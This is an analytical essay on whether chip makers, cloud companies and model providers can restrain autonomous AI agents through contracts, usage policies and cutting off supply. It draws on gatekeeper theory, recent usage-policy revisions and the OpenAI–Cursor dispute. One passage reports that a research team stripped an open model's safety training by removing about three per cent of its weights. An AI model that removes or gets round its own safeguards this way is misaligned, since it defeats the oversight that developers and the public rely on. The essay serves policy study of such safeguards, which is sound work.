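# Upstream suppliers as gatekeepers of autonomous AI agents

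## The suppliers behind an AI agent, and what makes a supplier a gatekeeper

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or making payments, without a person approving each step. The firm that builds an agent usually rents a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model on which others build products) from one company and computing power from another, which uses chips designed by a third. These companies are the agent's upstream suppliers. Because the agent cannot run without their products, lawyers and AI policy researchers have asked whether suppliers could limit how people deploy agents by writing restrictions into contracts, refusing to supply, or building limits into the product.

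In law, a gatekeeper is a private party that can stop misconduct or danger by withholding its cooperation. Most of the thinking behind the term concerns accountants, lawyers and banks. How well it fits AI suppliers depends on what each party in the supply chain knows and has the power to do.

### One agent and its suppliers

In a hypothetical but typical case, a small software firm sells hospitals a purchasing agent. A hospital's supply department gives the agent a login to the ordering system and a goal, such as keeping gloves, syringes and infusion sets in stock within a monthly budget. The firm's program runs on servers rented from a cloud company. It sends the model provider a text containing the goal, the current stock levels and a list of available actions (search a catalogue, compare prices, place an order). The model returns a next step, perhaps a search for gloves. The program runs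 the search, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model returns an order, which the program places.

Every step of the loop passes through the model provider's service, so the provider can halt the agent between any two steps by declining to answer. The cloud company can halt it by closing the firm's account. The chip maker has no similar way to halt the agent, because it sold its chips before the agent existed and takes no part in any order.

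The small firm here is the integrator, the party that combines supplied parts into a finished product, and the hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

| Party | What it controls | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Which companies can buy its chips | Its customers and their order sizes | What runs on the chips |
| Cloud company | The firm's account and computing capacity | Who pays, and how much computing they use | What the agent is for, unless it looks at the firm's code and data |
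| Model provider | The model's behaviour, who may use it, when it changes | The model's known weaknesses | The hospital's circumstances, beyond what the agent's text reveals |
| Small firm (integrator) | The agent's instructions, tools and spending limits; the choice of model and cloud | How the parts fit together | How the model reaches its answers |
| Hospital (deployer) | The goal, the budget, the login, whether a person checks orders | What a wrong order would do to patients | Weaknesses that others found further up the chain |

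Real supply chains are more complicated. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds data providers and intermediaries that adapt, monitor or host models for others. One company may also fill several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a cloud provider that also trains models and distributes applications, so the small firm's supplier may well be selling hospitals its own purchasing agent.

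Suppose the hospital changes its stock system to count gloves by the box instead of by the pair, and the agent orders a hundred times too many. The model provider may know that its model sometimes accepts implausible quantities, and the small firm knows that it set no limit on the size of an order, but only the hospital knows that the unit changed. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no single actor in such a chain has a complete picture of the system, for three reasons. Companies keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A company may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks come from the interaction of several companies' parts, so nobody can find them until the product is in use. The glove order is an example of the third, and it isn't clear that more openness between the parties would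 have prevented it.

### Kraakman's conditions

The modern account of gatekeepers comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers* (subtitled *The Anatomy of a Third-Party Enforcement Strategy*), asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit a wrong nor chiefly profit from it, but could have prevented it. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud were leading examples. He called liability of this kind gatekeeper liability where the third party can disrupt the misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out the four conditions under which Kraakman thought it proper to compel someone to keep the gate:

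1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers would deter it.
2. Private parties lack sufficient reason of their own to act as gatekeepers.
3. The gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else they could deal with.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also took into account the burden on innocent third parties, because a supplier that must police its customers becomes harder for all of them to deal with.

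Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, gives several reasons penalties fail to deter, including that some wrongdoers can't be identified or located and others have too few assets to pay. A small software firm could easily fall into the latter group, because the harm its agent does to a hospital might exceed everything the firm owns. On reliability, Hu worries that a wrongdoer whom one gatekeeper turns away can look for another who is less vigilant or easier to corrupt. Reliability is the hardest condition for AI suppliers to meet, since a refusal from one model provider achieves little if the customer can quickly rent a similar model elsewhere.

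Zittrain summarises several kinds of gatekeeper that Kraakman distinguished. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail a simple test. A chaperone has a long and close relationship with the client, and monitors and influences what the client does. A whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities. A model provider that bans an account acts as a bouncer. It could become a chaperone to a few large customers, but hardly to every small firm that signs up with a payment card. Whistleblowing requires the least work from a supplier. Andrew Tuch's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules, under which gatekeepers would only have to report a suspicion, without doing anything further to disrupt the wrongdoing.

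The theory needs some adjustment to cover AI agents, because Kraakman wrote about misconduct and nobody in the glove order did anything wrong on purpose. Such an accident is in one way easier to prevent than misconduct, because the hospital would want it stopped and will not look for a laxer supplier. But it may also be harder to notice, since the customer behaves exactly as an honest customer would.

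### Appointed gatekeepers and accidental ones

The law makes some businesses gatekeepers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and deny boarding in specified cases, and to banks, which must keep customer records and act against illicit flows of money. Others are gatekeepers only because people need what they sell. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeeping can arise from the nature of an activity, as when a bookshop chooses which books to order. Most of the power that AI suppliers hold over agents is of this second kind. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions as significant gatekeepers to what agents can do, through the rules they set for access to their services and data.

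The distinction matters because an appointed gatekeeper has a duty, a rule defining what it must stop, and an authority that can punish it for failing. An accidental gatekeeper has only the power to stop things, which it may leave unused or use for purposes unrelated to safety. Laidlaw adds that such companies are not agents of the state, that the norms of public service do not bind them, and that the older theory paid little attention to the rights of the people gatekeepers shut out.

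The line between the two is moving in Europe. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act assigns duties to three roles: the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system that uses it (the small firm in the hospital example), and the deployer (the hospital). A voluntary code of practice under the Act also asks providers of the most capable models to restrict or hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable. This makes the provider an appointed gatekeeper for its own model but does not oblige it to vet each customer's agent.

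### The argument for relying on suppliers

The argument for relying on suppliers to limit agents requires four premises to hold. Suppliers must have leverage, meaning that a customer they refuse cannot simply carry on. They must know enough to tell a dangerous deployment from a harmless one. They must have a reason to refuse the dangerous one, even though they lose a sale. And they must have the authority to decide, so that other people have grounds to accept their refusals as legitimate. A supplier with leverage but no knowledge cannot tell which customers to cut off, and one that knows about a danger but earns money from it may prefer to say nothing.

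These premises partly overlap with Kraakman's conditions. Leverage corresponds to his requirement of reliable prevention, and knowledge to his requirement of affordable detection. They differ on incentive. Kraakman treated a lack of private incentive as a reason for the law to step in, whereas the argument for relying on suppliers as they are assumes that the incentive already exists. Someone who doubts that assumption can still favour supplier control, but only with a law that creates the incentive. Authority hardly came up for Kraakman because the law had already defined the frauds he wanted stopped, whereas it has not defined many of the things an agent might do badly.

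Market structure gives the leverage premise some support. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. One, HubSpot's Breeze, supported only OpenAI's models. Yet 9 of the 30 let the user choose among providers, which weakens any single provider's hold. The Index also selected for widely used products and excluded agents built for one domain, such as the hospital's purchasing agent, and Staufer and colleagues warn that patterns may differ among smaller agents.

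Customers stay with one AI model mostly because of the work they have already put into building on it. Hopkins and colleagues note that an application built around one model's idiosyncrasies can be costly to move. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) presents a formal economic model of a single provider that sells AI model access to application developers and competes with them through its own application. Such a provider has a motive for foreclosure (shutting rivals out) and can do so by means other than price. The motive is strongest where a product depends on one AI model's particular features, and it fades where routing software lets developers switch cheaply. Because the economic model has only one provider, it isolates the motive but cannot show how strong it is among several competing providers. It still complicates the incentive premise, because a provider may refuse the small firm for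 a reason unrelated to the hospital's safety.

The older literature on gatekeepers' incentives is not encouraging either. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015) traces scandals such as Enron partly to failures by accountants, lawyers and bankers, whose main job is to provide services for a fee, not to detect misconduct. Laidlaw notes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent, which is part of what makes them useful. This is less true of a model provider that charges by usage, because it earns money from every step an agent takes, including harmful ones.

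Several gatekeepers together might make up for the weakness of each. Writing about securities fraud, the legal scholar Andrew Tuch pointed out in *Multiple Gatekeepers* that several interdependent gatekeepers act on one business transaction and together form a web of protection. Earlier work had mostly considered one gatekeeper at a time. An AI agent likewise has a chip maker, a cloud company and a model provider behind it. Several checks can catch more problems than a single check, but each company may also assume that another is checking.

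### The proposal for cloud companies

Heim and colleagues worked out an early version of the argument in detail, for companies that rent out computing power. They chose these companies because there are few of them, because each typically serves several AI firms, and because computing hardware is easy to detect, to measure and to withhold. They propose that such a company take on four functions:

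- As a securer, it protects its customers' models and data against theft and attack.
- As a record keeper, it collects high-level information on who uses how much computing power.
- As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and some properties of what they run.
- As an enforcer, it restricts access for customers that break the rules, for example by refusing to run an unlicensed model or by disabling a system that spreads like a computer worm.

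Typically, the company would notice a violation while verifying, report it to the regulator, and limit the customer's access to computing power.

Cloud companies already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a large job is training a model or running one, and how much computing power it uses. It is not enough to tell what data went into training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Finding that out would require access to the customer's code and data, or new techniques for proving such facts without revealing anything else.

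The proposal's main strength is that it avoids the voluntary argument's problems with incentive and authority. Governments would write the rules and cloud companies would be legally obliged to follow them, so the scheme does not assume that companies want to refuse customers or are entitled to choose whom to refuse. Leverage remains a difficulty. Heim and colleagues accept that customers might move to countries with looser oversight, and they say the scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it. Their case study was also a US measure, Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked.

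The scheme would mostly not cover the hospital's agent. Heim and colleagues target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more on computing. They exclude services that offer access to a ready-made model, which is what the small firm rents. The scheme would cover the model provider, as a very large user of computing power, and would affect the purchasing agent only through what the provider did in response.

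### Cars and aircraft as a comparison

The car and aircraft industries have dealt with divided knowledge for much longer. A parts supplier makes a braking unit or an engine. A manufacturer, the integrator, combines it with thousands of other parts. An operator, such as a driver, a fleet owner or an airline, uses the result. A regulator sets safety requirements and can force a recall or, for aircraft, issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying. The supplier, manufacturer and operator correspond roughly to the model provider, the small firm and the hospital. The regulator's role is much less developed in AI. Reed and colleagues note that rules for self-driving vehicles tend to rely on testing and certification before use, as under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, and the European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems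 until December 2027 and August 2028.

Comparing AI suppliers with suppliers of physical parts is useful because, after parts failed and people died, investigators and courts established what the suppliers knew and what they did about it. Suppliers of physical parts were probably also better placed to control hazards than AI suppliers are. Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity, redundancy and established practices that let people in other industries trace a failure to one part and isolate it. An AI supplier would have had less information for spotting the hazards that parts suppliers overlooked.

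The analogy breaks down because a supplier can withdraw software remotely. A company that discovers a fault in its brakes cannot remove them from cars already on the road, although remote updates now let carmakers change the software around them. A model provider can stop serving the small firm within minutes. In 2006, Zittrain predicted that regulators would press software authors to make programs that they could recall or modify after a user had obtained them. However, a provider cannot withdraw an open-weight model once the customer has downloaded its trained parameters and can run it alone. Withdrawing a model may also do harm, for example if the hospital's ordering stops on a day when infusion sets are running low.

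The other difference is that nobody designed the model for this product. A brake supplier works to the carmaker's specification and knows the weight and speed of the vehicle. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks and fit into many products, and its provider never saw a specification from the hospital. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model sits inside a particular agent, with particular tools, in a particular setting. They add that some faults, such as a tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, are better corrected once in the model than separately by every firm that builds on it. But a correction to the model reaches every customer. If a provider made its model more cautious about large orders for the hospital's sake, the model would also become more cautious for a building contractor.

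## What suppliers' contracts forbid, and whether the terms bind

A contract can draw distinctions that a change to the model cannot. A model provider worried about large automated orders could write a rule that applies to hospitals but not to building contractors. Most such rules are in the supplier's usage policy, the part of its terms that lists what customers may not do with the product. The policy is usually a separate web page that customers accept along with the main contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for instance, expressly include the usage policy in the contract with the user.

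### Human review, weapons and agents

Two of the largest model providers rewrote their policies in late 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November. Both require a person to check what an AI system does when the stakes are high, but they define high stakes differently.

Anthropic's rules cover recommendations the AI makes about a particular individual in eleven areas, including medical treatment, credit, hiring, housing and public benefits. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone passes it on or acts on it. That person remains responsible for the outcome, and the individual must be told that AI was involved. Some wholly favourable decisions need no review, so an insurer may let Claude approve and pay a claim in full, but not reduce one without review.

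These rules cover more than they did a year earlier. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) introduced a version that took effect in September 2025, whose high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. The 2026 text has no such limit, so it also covers an employer that uses Claude internally to rank job applicants. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, notes that the revision also loosened some rules, removing journalism from the high-risk list and ending the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by political campaigns.

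Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but the controls on physical actions are new. They apply when hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and could hurt someone, for example by driving a vehicle, adjusting a drug dose or running an industrial process. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If the equipment loses its connection to Anthropic, it must stop or hold a safe state. The equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model, must also enforce limits on variables such as speed, force and dose. In the car industry, the manufacturer usually writes specifications for its parts suppliers, but here the supplier of a part is writing one for the finished machine.

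OpenAI's rule is shorter and vaguer. It bars the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and treats as high-stakes any action, decision or transaction that materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The areas it lists include medicine, credit, critical infrastructure and the safety components of products.

The two policies would have different consequences for the hospital's purchasing agent. An agent built on Claude could order gloves and infusion sets without human review, because Anthropic exempts business operations that do not advise on or decide about a specific individual. Under OpenAI's rule, the need for review depends on whether an order materially affects patients' safety. An order that left a ward without infusion sets would, but a routine one probably would not, and the firm can't know in advance which kind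 the next order will be. A cautious firm would have a person approve every order, though a less cautious one could decide that the rule was never meant to cover stationery and gloves.

The December 2024 version of Google's rule resembled OpenAI's. It prohibited automated decisions that materially harm individual rights without human supervision in domains such as employment, healthcare and finance. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, quote it in their comparison of the industry's terms, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025).

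Anthropic and OpenAI have strict general rules on weapons, but both leave room to negotiate. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits designing or testing weapons, writing software for targeting or fire control, and mounting weapons on drones or other autonomous platforms. OpenAI prohibits the development, procurement or use of weapons. Neither rule has an exception for weapons under human control. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers where it judges the safeguards adequate, although the Pentagon has refused to accept such restrictions. OpenAI requires prior approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and it grants named partners exceptions case by case, on the condition that people keep judgement over decisions such as the use of force. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that express permissions in existing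 agreements continue to apply. The published policy is therefore a starting point for the largest and most consequential customers, and outsiders generally cannot see the final terms.

Both companies deal with agents mainly by making the people who use them responsible. Anthropic's users must ensure that the agents they build or deploy comply with the policy, including in whatever the agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer who uses OpenAI's own agent features must set appropriate limits, review what the agent does, and answer for purchases made on the customer's behalf. This puts the duty of oversight on the party that knows most about the circumstances, as the hospital did in the glove order. The provider also doesn't have to judge whether any particular agent is safe to deploy.

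OpenAI used to make that judgement. Its policy change log records a 2022 "App Review" process in which developers submitted their applications for approval. In October 2022 OpenAI let developers launch without waiting for an answer, and on 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register applications. It replaced the review with automated and manual monitoring for violations. The 2022 review was much closer to Kraakman's bouncer than the present system is, since OpenAI knew what each product was for before the public could use it. OpenAI can still refuse a dangerous application, but its standard terms don't require developers to describe their applications to it first.

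### Cloud companies and chip makers

The terms of cloud providers, further up the supply chain, have less to do with agents. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each have a general acceptable use policy for their clouds, on matters such as crime, hacking and spam, and additional rules for AI. Amazon's responsible AI policy forbids customers to use its AI services to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because it permits weapons that a person controls. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services calls for human oversight of decisions that seriously affect a person's legal position, finances or safety. Google Cloud's terms have long excluded activities in which a failure could be expected to kill or injure people, such as life support.

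A firm that rents a model through a cloud company has to comply with the rules of both the cloud company and the model's developer, since Anthropic applies its policy to customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers. Where the rules differ, the stricter rule governs in practice. For example, a company that wanted Claude to help aim a weapon under human control could not rely on Amazon's more permissive wording.

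Nvidia sells its chips outright, which makes it hard to attach conditions to their use, but it can attach conditions to the software they need. Its licence for the GeForce driver, which runs its consumer graphics cards, forbids deployment in data centres. This restriction pushes data-centre operators towards Nvidia's more expensive products and is unrelated to safety. Nvidia also releases its own AI models. Under the Open Model License it introduced in 2024, users lost their rights if they disabled a model's safety guardrail without substituting a similar one, but that clause did not cover agents running another company's model on Nvidia's chips.

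### Limits that protect the supplier's business

Model providers' terms also restrict customers in order to protect revenue. Henderson and Lemley collected clauses in which eight providers forbade customers to use a service or its outputs to build competing models, or restricted similar reuse. Microsoft, for example, barred customers from using its AI services to create or improve any other AI service.

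OpenAI gives a safety reason for its version of the ban. Training another model on OpenAI's outputs can transfer capabilities without the safeguards that came with them, so a model could learn how to attack computer networks without learning to refuse to do so. The reason is sound, but the ban covers only models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's own. It would not cover a dangerous model that did not compete with OpenAI.

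A few terms protect neither the public nor suppliers' revenue. For example, Anthropic now prohibits sustained and needless cruelty to its models, but only in extreme cases with no discernible purpose, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026).

In late 2026 Google had to explain publicly which of its limits it would enforce, and how. On 28 November a developer posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled the developer's entire account, including email. Other developers thought the cause was Antigravity, Google's tool for running coding agents, and worried that they could lose everything they kept with Google if they broke the tool's terms. *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) reports that Google restored the account the next day. The account had been unused until its owner activated a gifted trial, which triggered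 Google's automated fraud checks. Google said that Antigravity had nothing to do with it.

Google rewrote the Antigravity terms anyway, on 1 December. Someone who breaks them now loses access only to Antigravity, with a right to appeal, and users may run the unmodified tool from inside other software. Google kept its bans on three practices:

- letting other software borrow the login token of an Antigravity subscription
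- offering the raw model to other programs through a proxy
- sharing or pooling accounts

All three are ways of getting more out of a subscription than Google meant to sell, and Google probably forbids them mainly because they cost it money. There is some safety argument against them too, since a pooled account hides who is using the model, but an agent that runs on a borrowed login isn't obviously more dangerous than the same agent running inside Antigravity.

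The episode also shows that a supplier's power over a customer can come from the other products it sells. One developer pointed out that a user banned from a rival's coding tool loses a coding tool, whereas Google could take away an email address on which the user's whole life depends. Google disclaimed that threat in writing within three days of the first complaint.

### Passing restrictions down the chain

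The hospital has signed nothing with the model provider. Anthropic's policy addresses end users of products that contain Claude, among others, but being mentioned in a contract does not make someone a party to it. Suppliers therefore use flow-down clauses, which require customers to impose the supplier's restrictions on their own customers. OpenAI's service terms contain modest examples. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models must ensure that their end users follow the technical documentation, and those that use the synthetic voice feature must require end users to disclose that the speech is AI-generated.

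Suppose the model provider wanted a person to approve every order above a certain size. The small software firm would promise the provider that its customers will comply, and would put the same rule in its contract with the hospital. If the hospital ignored the rule, the provider normally could not sue it, because the two have no contract. The provider could hold the software firm to its promise, or close the firm's account, which would also stop the agent at every other hospital the firm serves. The firm could sue the hospital but would be reluctant to sue its own customer. Naming the provider in the hospital's contract as a beneficiary with the right to enforce it can partly solve this. The provider would still depend on the firm to include that term, and on somebody to tell it that the hospital had stopped checking orders.

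Copies can also fall out of date. The data platform Databricks has carried in its documentation a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) dated 29 October 2025, which OpenAI has since replaced. Anyone who relied on that copy after 20 November 2026 would miss the newer wording on high-stakes actions.

OpenAI's latest revision requires companies that give others direct access to its models, such as routers that send each request to whichever model suits it, to get its prior approval. Eastmoney (2026), in *OpenAI更新使用政策*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, adds that approved partners must adopt safeguards consistent with OpenAI's standards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement. This passes OpenAI's rules down much more strongly than a sentence about end users, because the intermediary must do part of the enforcement. It may also help OpenAI commercially, because routers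 make developers less dependent on it and it can now decide which routers may offer its models. The requirement does not apply to an application that merely uses OpenAI's models to power its features, so the firm that sells the purchasing agent would need no approval.

### What a supplier could sue for

Henderson and Lemley conclude that a model provider may have little chance in court even against a customer who did agree to the terms. A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid, so a restriction in a licence has force only if the licensor owns something. They argue that AI companies probably own neither their models' outputs nor their weights (the trained parameters). American copyright protects works with a human author, and the companies themselves often disclaim ownership of outputs or assign the rights to the user. The weights are a long list of numbers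 produced by automated training, and a court could well regard them as purely functional. If copyright protects neither, copying them is not infringement.

The provider's most natural claim is breach of contract, because it does not require ownership. Henderson and Lemley see several obstacles. The provider must show that the defendant agreed to the terms, and many people who use a model's output never did. Federal copyright law also preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that protect the same rights as copyright. Courts in some parts of the United States therefore refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows, while courts elsewhere are more willing. Antitrust law and related doctrines may also void terms that restrict competition.

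Henderson and Lemley expect the clauses against competitors to fare even worse in court than the clauses on responsible use. The likely reason is that a ban on training a rival model with someone's outputs is close to a ban on copying, whereas a ban on harassment is not. Yet a company has more to gain from suing over the competitor clauses, which makes it harder to rely on companies to police responsible use. A provider that sued a hospital for skipping human review would also struggle to put a figure on its damages, because contract damages normally compensate the claimant's own loss and the provider would have lost nothing.

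Three further claims are available in principle, and Henderson and Lemley think them unlikely to help:

- The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. If a model and its outputs are not copyrighted, the law has nothing to protect.
- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. A customer with a valid account has authorised access, and in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that using permitted access for an improper purpose does not violate the Act.
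- Trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's property, generally requires some harm to the property. Ordinary requests to a model, however objectionable their purpose, don't damage the provider's servers.

Much of this argument is specific to the United States, and a court elsewhere might enforce the same terms. The argument is also untested. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no model creator that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, despite good opportunities. The licences of openly available image generators prohibit harassment, yet people have used them to make sexual images of others without consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that did this, but the companies that made the models did not. Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains the absence of lawsuits, since some of these companies are among the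 largest in the world.

The absence of lawsuits is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a provider that can close an account in minutes has little need to sue, and suing a customer would advertise the misuse. Closing accounts remains possible even if the objections to the terms hold, because a company needs no copyright to stop providing a service. OpenAI used this remedy in 2024 against a developer who had built an imitation of the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. It also works better against agents than against most other uses of a model. Someone who has already generated a misleading article can keep it after losing the account, but an agent needs the model again for its next step.

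A provider has to find the right account before it can close it. Henderson and Lemley note that this requires detailed monitoring of what users do, which raises privacy problems, and that it is unclear how much providers monitor users in this way. They also found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice, even though the providers' terms said that customers should not use the models to give professional advice.

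### Licences for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off a user by closing an account, so it depends on the licence alone. Such licences can prohibit specific uses. For example, the one for the image generator Stable Diffusion prohibited using the model to provide medical advice, and Meta's policy for Llama 2 listed prohibited high-risk uses. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, asked whether open models could reduce equity in AI systems that affect rights and safety, and Meta cited the policy in its answer.

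The ownership problem is more serious for these licences than for an online service. Traditional open-source licences rely on copyright, since someone who ignores the conditions is copying without permission. If copyright does not protect the weights, the licence cannot be enforced this way. The developer could argue that anyone who downloaded the model from its site agreed to a contract, but that person can pass the file to someone else who never agreed to it.

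Meta had little control over Llama once copies appeared on unofficial sites. It sent DMCA takedown requests, but recipients began to contest them, and the company eventually gave up as the copies spread. Anyone who holds the weights can also strip out the model's safety training. A team that included Henderson did so by removing about three per cent of the weights.

California has tried to give such licences legal backing. Its AI Transparency Act requires covered AI companies to put hidden markers in generated content so that it can be traced. A company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep this function. If it learns that a licensee has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The statute itself imposes this duty to stop, so the duty seems not to depend on whether anyone owns the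 weights. But the company can revoke a licence only if it knows who holds one, and revoking it does not delete the licensee's copy of the weights.

Henderson and Lemley would rather rely on rules like the licensee's duty to stop than on licences. They think statutes, rather than companies' terms, should separate good uses of AI from bad ones, and they urge policymakers to be cautious about promises of private enforcement. They admit to being of two minds, because they think courts have been too willing to enforce whatever a company posts on a web page, but also that some of these terms are good for the world and it would be a loss if nobody could enforce them. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, consider reforms that would go further, including voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Such a penalty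 would give providers a reason to delete any clause they did not expect to be able to enforce, which might include some safety clauses.

### Customers who comply without a lawsuit

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley is that most contracts work without a court. Hospitals, banks and large software companies employ lawyers who read the terms, and these organizations don't want to be caught breaking them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, tells German product teams that although Anthropic may present its policy changes as clarifications, a customer or their own legal department can now hold the explicit wording against them. None of this requires Anthropic to act. A hospital, for example, could refuse to buy an agent whose maker can't show that it follows the model provider's policy.

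Some evidence suggests that terms change behaviour whether or not a court would uphold them. In late 2023 the image company Midjourney threatened in its terms to come and find users whose copyright infringement cost it money. Researchers investigating whether image models reproduce copyrighted material complained that the clause discouraged such work, and the company then removed it. During the Antigravity episode at least one developer put off using a product that the terms allowed, because the possible penalty seemed severe. In both cases the people who held back were doing nothing harmful, and a group running a disinformation campaign would probably have ignored the same terms.

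Enforceability matters less for accidents, which mostly happen to customers who follow rules. A warehouse robot maker may well make its robots stop when the connection fails because Anthropic's policy requires it, without asking whether the policy is enforceable. But a rule can prevent only the accidents its author anticipated. A firm could have built the hospital's agent on Claude and followed the whole policy, and the agent could still have ordered a hundred times too many gloves.

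Hopkins and colleagues observe that big enterprise users can have notable influence over model providers, whereas individuals shape the market mostly in aggregate. One way large customers can influence the terms is by seeking the exceptions that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to governments and approved partners. A large hospital group that found a human-review rule too expensive could ask for an exception, and the provider would have to decide whether keeping the rule was worth the risk of losing the contract. The small software firm would have to accept the policy as published or use another model.

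## Cutting off supply, and whether the customer can go elsewhere

If the small software firm can easily switch to another model, its provider cannot ask much of it. A supplier's leverage comes from its power to refuse service, and it is reduced by substitution, the customer's ability to switch to a supplier that does not refuse. Suppose the purchasing agent earns the firm $100,000 a year on its present model. On the next best model it would make more mistakes and earn $90,000, and the firm would have to spend $5,000 rewriting instructions and repeating tests. Losing its provider would then cost the firm $15,000 in the first year, rather than the full $100,000.

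That smaller figure limits the conditions a provider can impose. If the provider requires a person to check large orders and the checks cost $8,000 a year, the firm will pay for them and stay. If they cost $30,000, the firm will leave, and hospitals will get the same agent without the checks, running on another company's model. The provider's refusal would stop the agent altogether only if the firm had no other model on which the agent was worth running. So a threat to cut off supply can improve a deployment even when an actual cutoff would achieve nothing because the firm would switch models.

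Nobody knows these numbers, so a provider has to guess how much its customers would tolerate. The best evidence is what customers did when a supplier refused them or threatened to. Two recent disputes involve AI companies. Three older ones, over a camera chip, tyres and aircraft engines, are useful because enough time has passed to see what became of the product.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets developers work with AI agents and choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its future models at all.

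In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. As evidence, it said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). It also wrote that, as AI grew more capable, it had a new level of accountability for how customers used its forthcoming model, Astra.

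OpenAI also had commercial reasons to leave. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), a market analysis, points out that OpenAI sells its own coding agent, Codex, and that the withdrawal would remove a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models. Cursor also generates many OpenAI outputs on the very tasks that would help SpaceX train its own model, Grok, though nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing them. The stated reason and the commercial one overlap almost completely, because the term OpenAI expected SpaceX to break protects OpenAI's business.

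OpenAI did not need to prove that anyone had broken that term, because its agreement with Cursor let it cancel for a limited time after a change of control, meaning a change in Cursor's ownership. This avoids most of the obstacles that Henderson and Lemley describe, since a company that only ends a contract has no claim to prove in court. But this kind of right depends on who owns the customer, not on what the customer's agents do. The time limit also forced OpenAI to decide within weeks of the purchase, before the new owner had much chance to behave well or badly.

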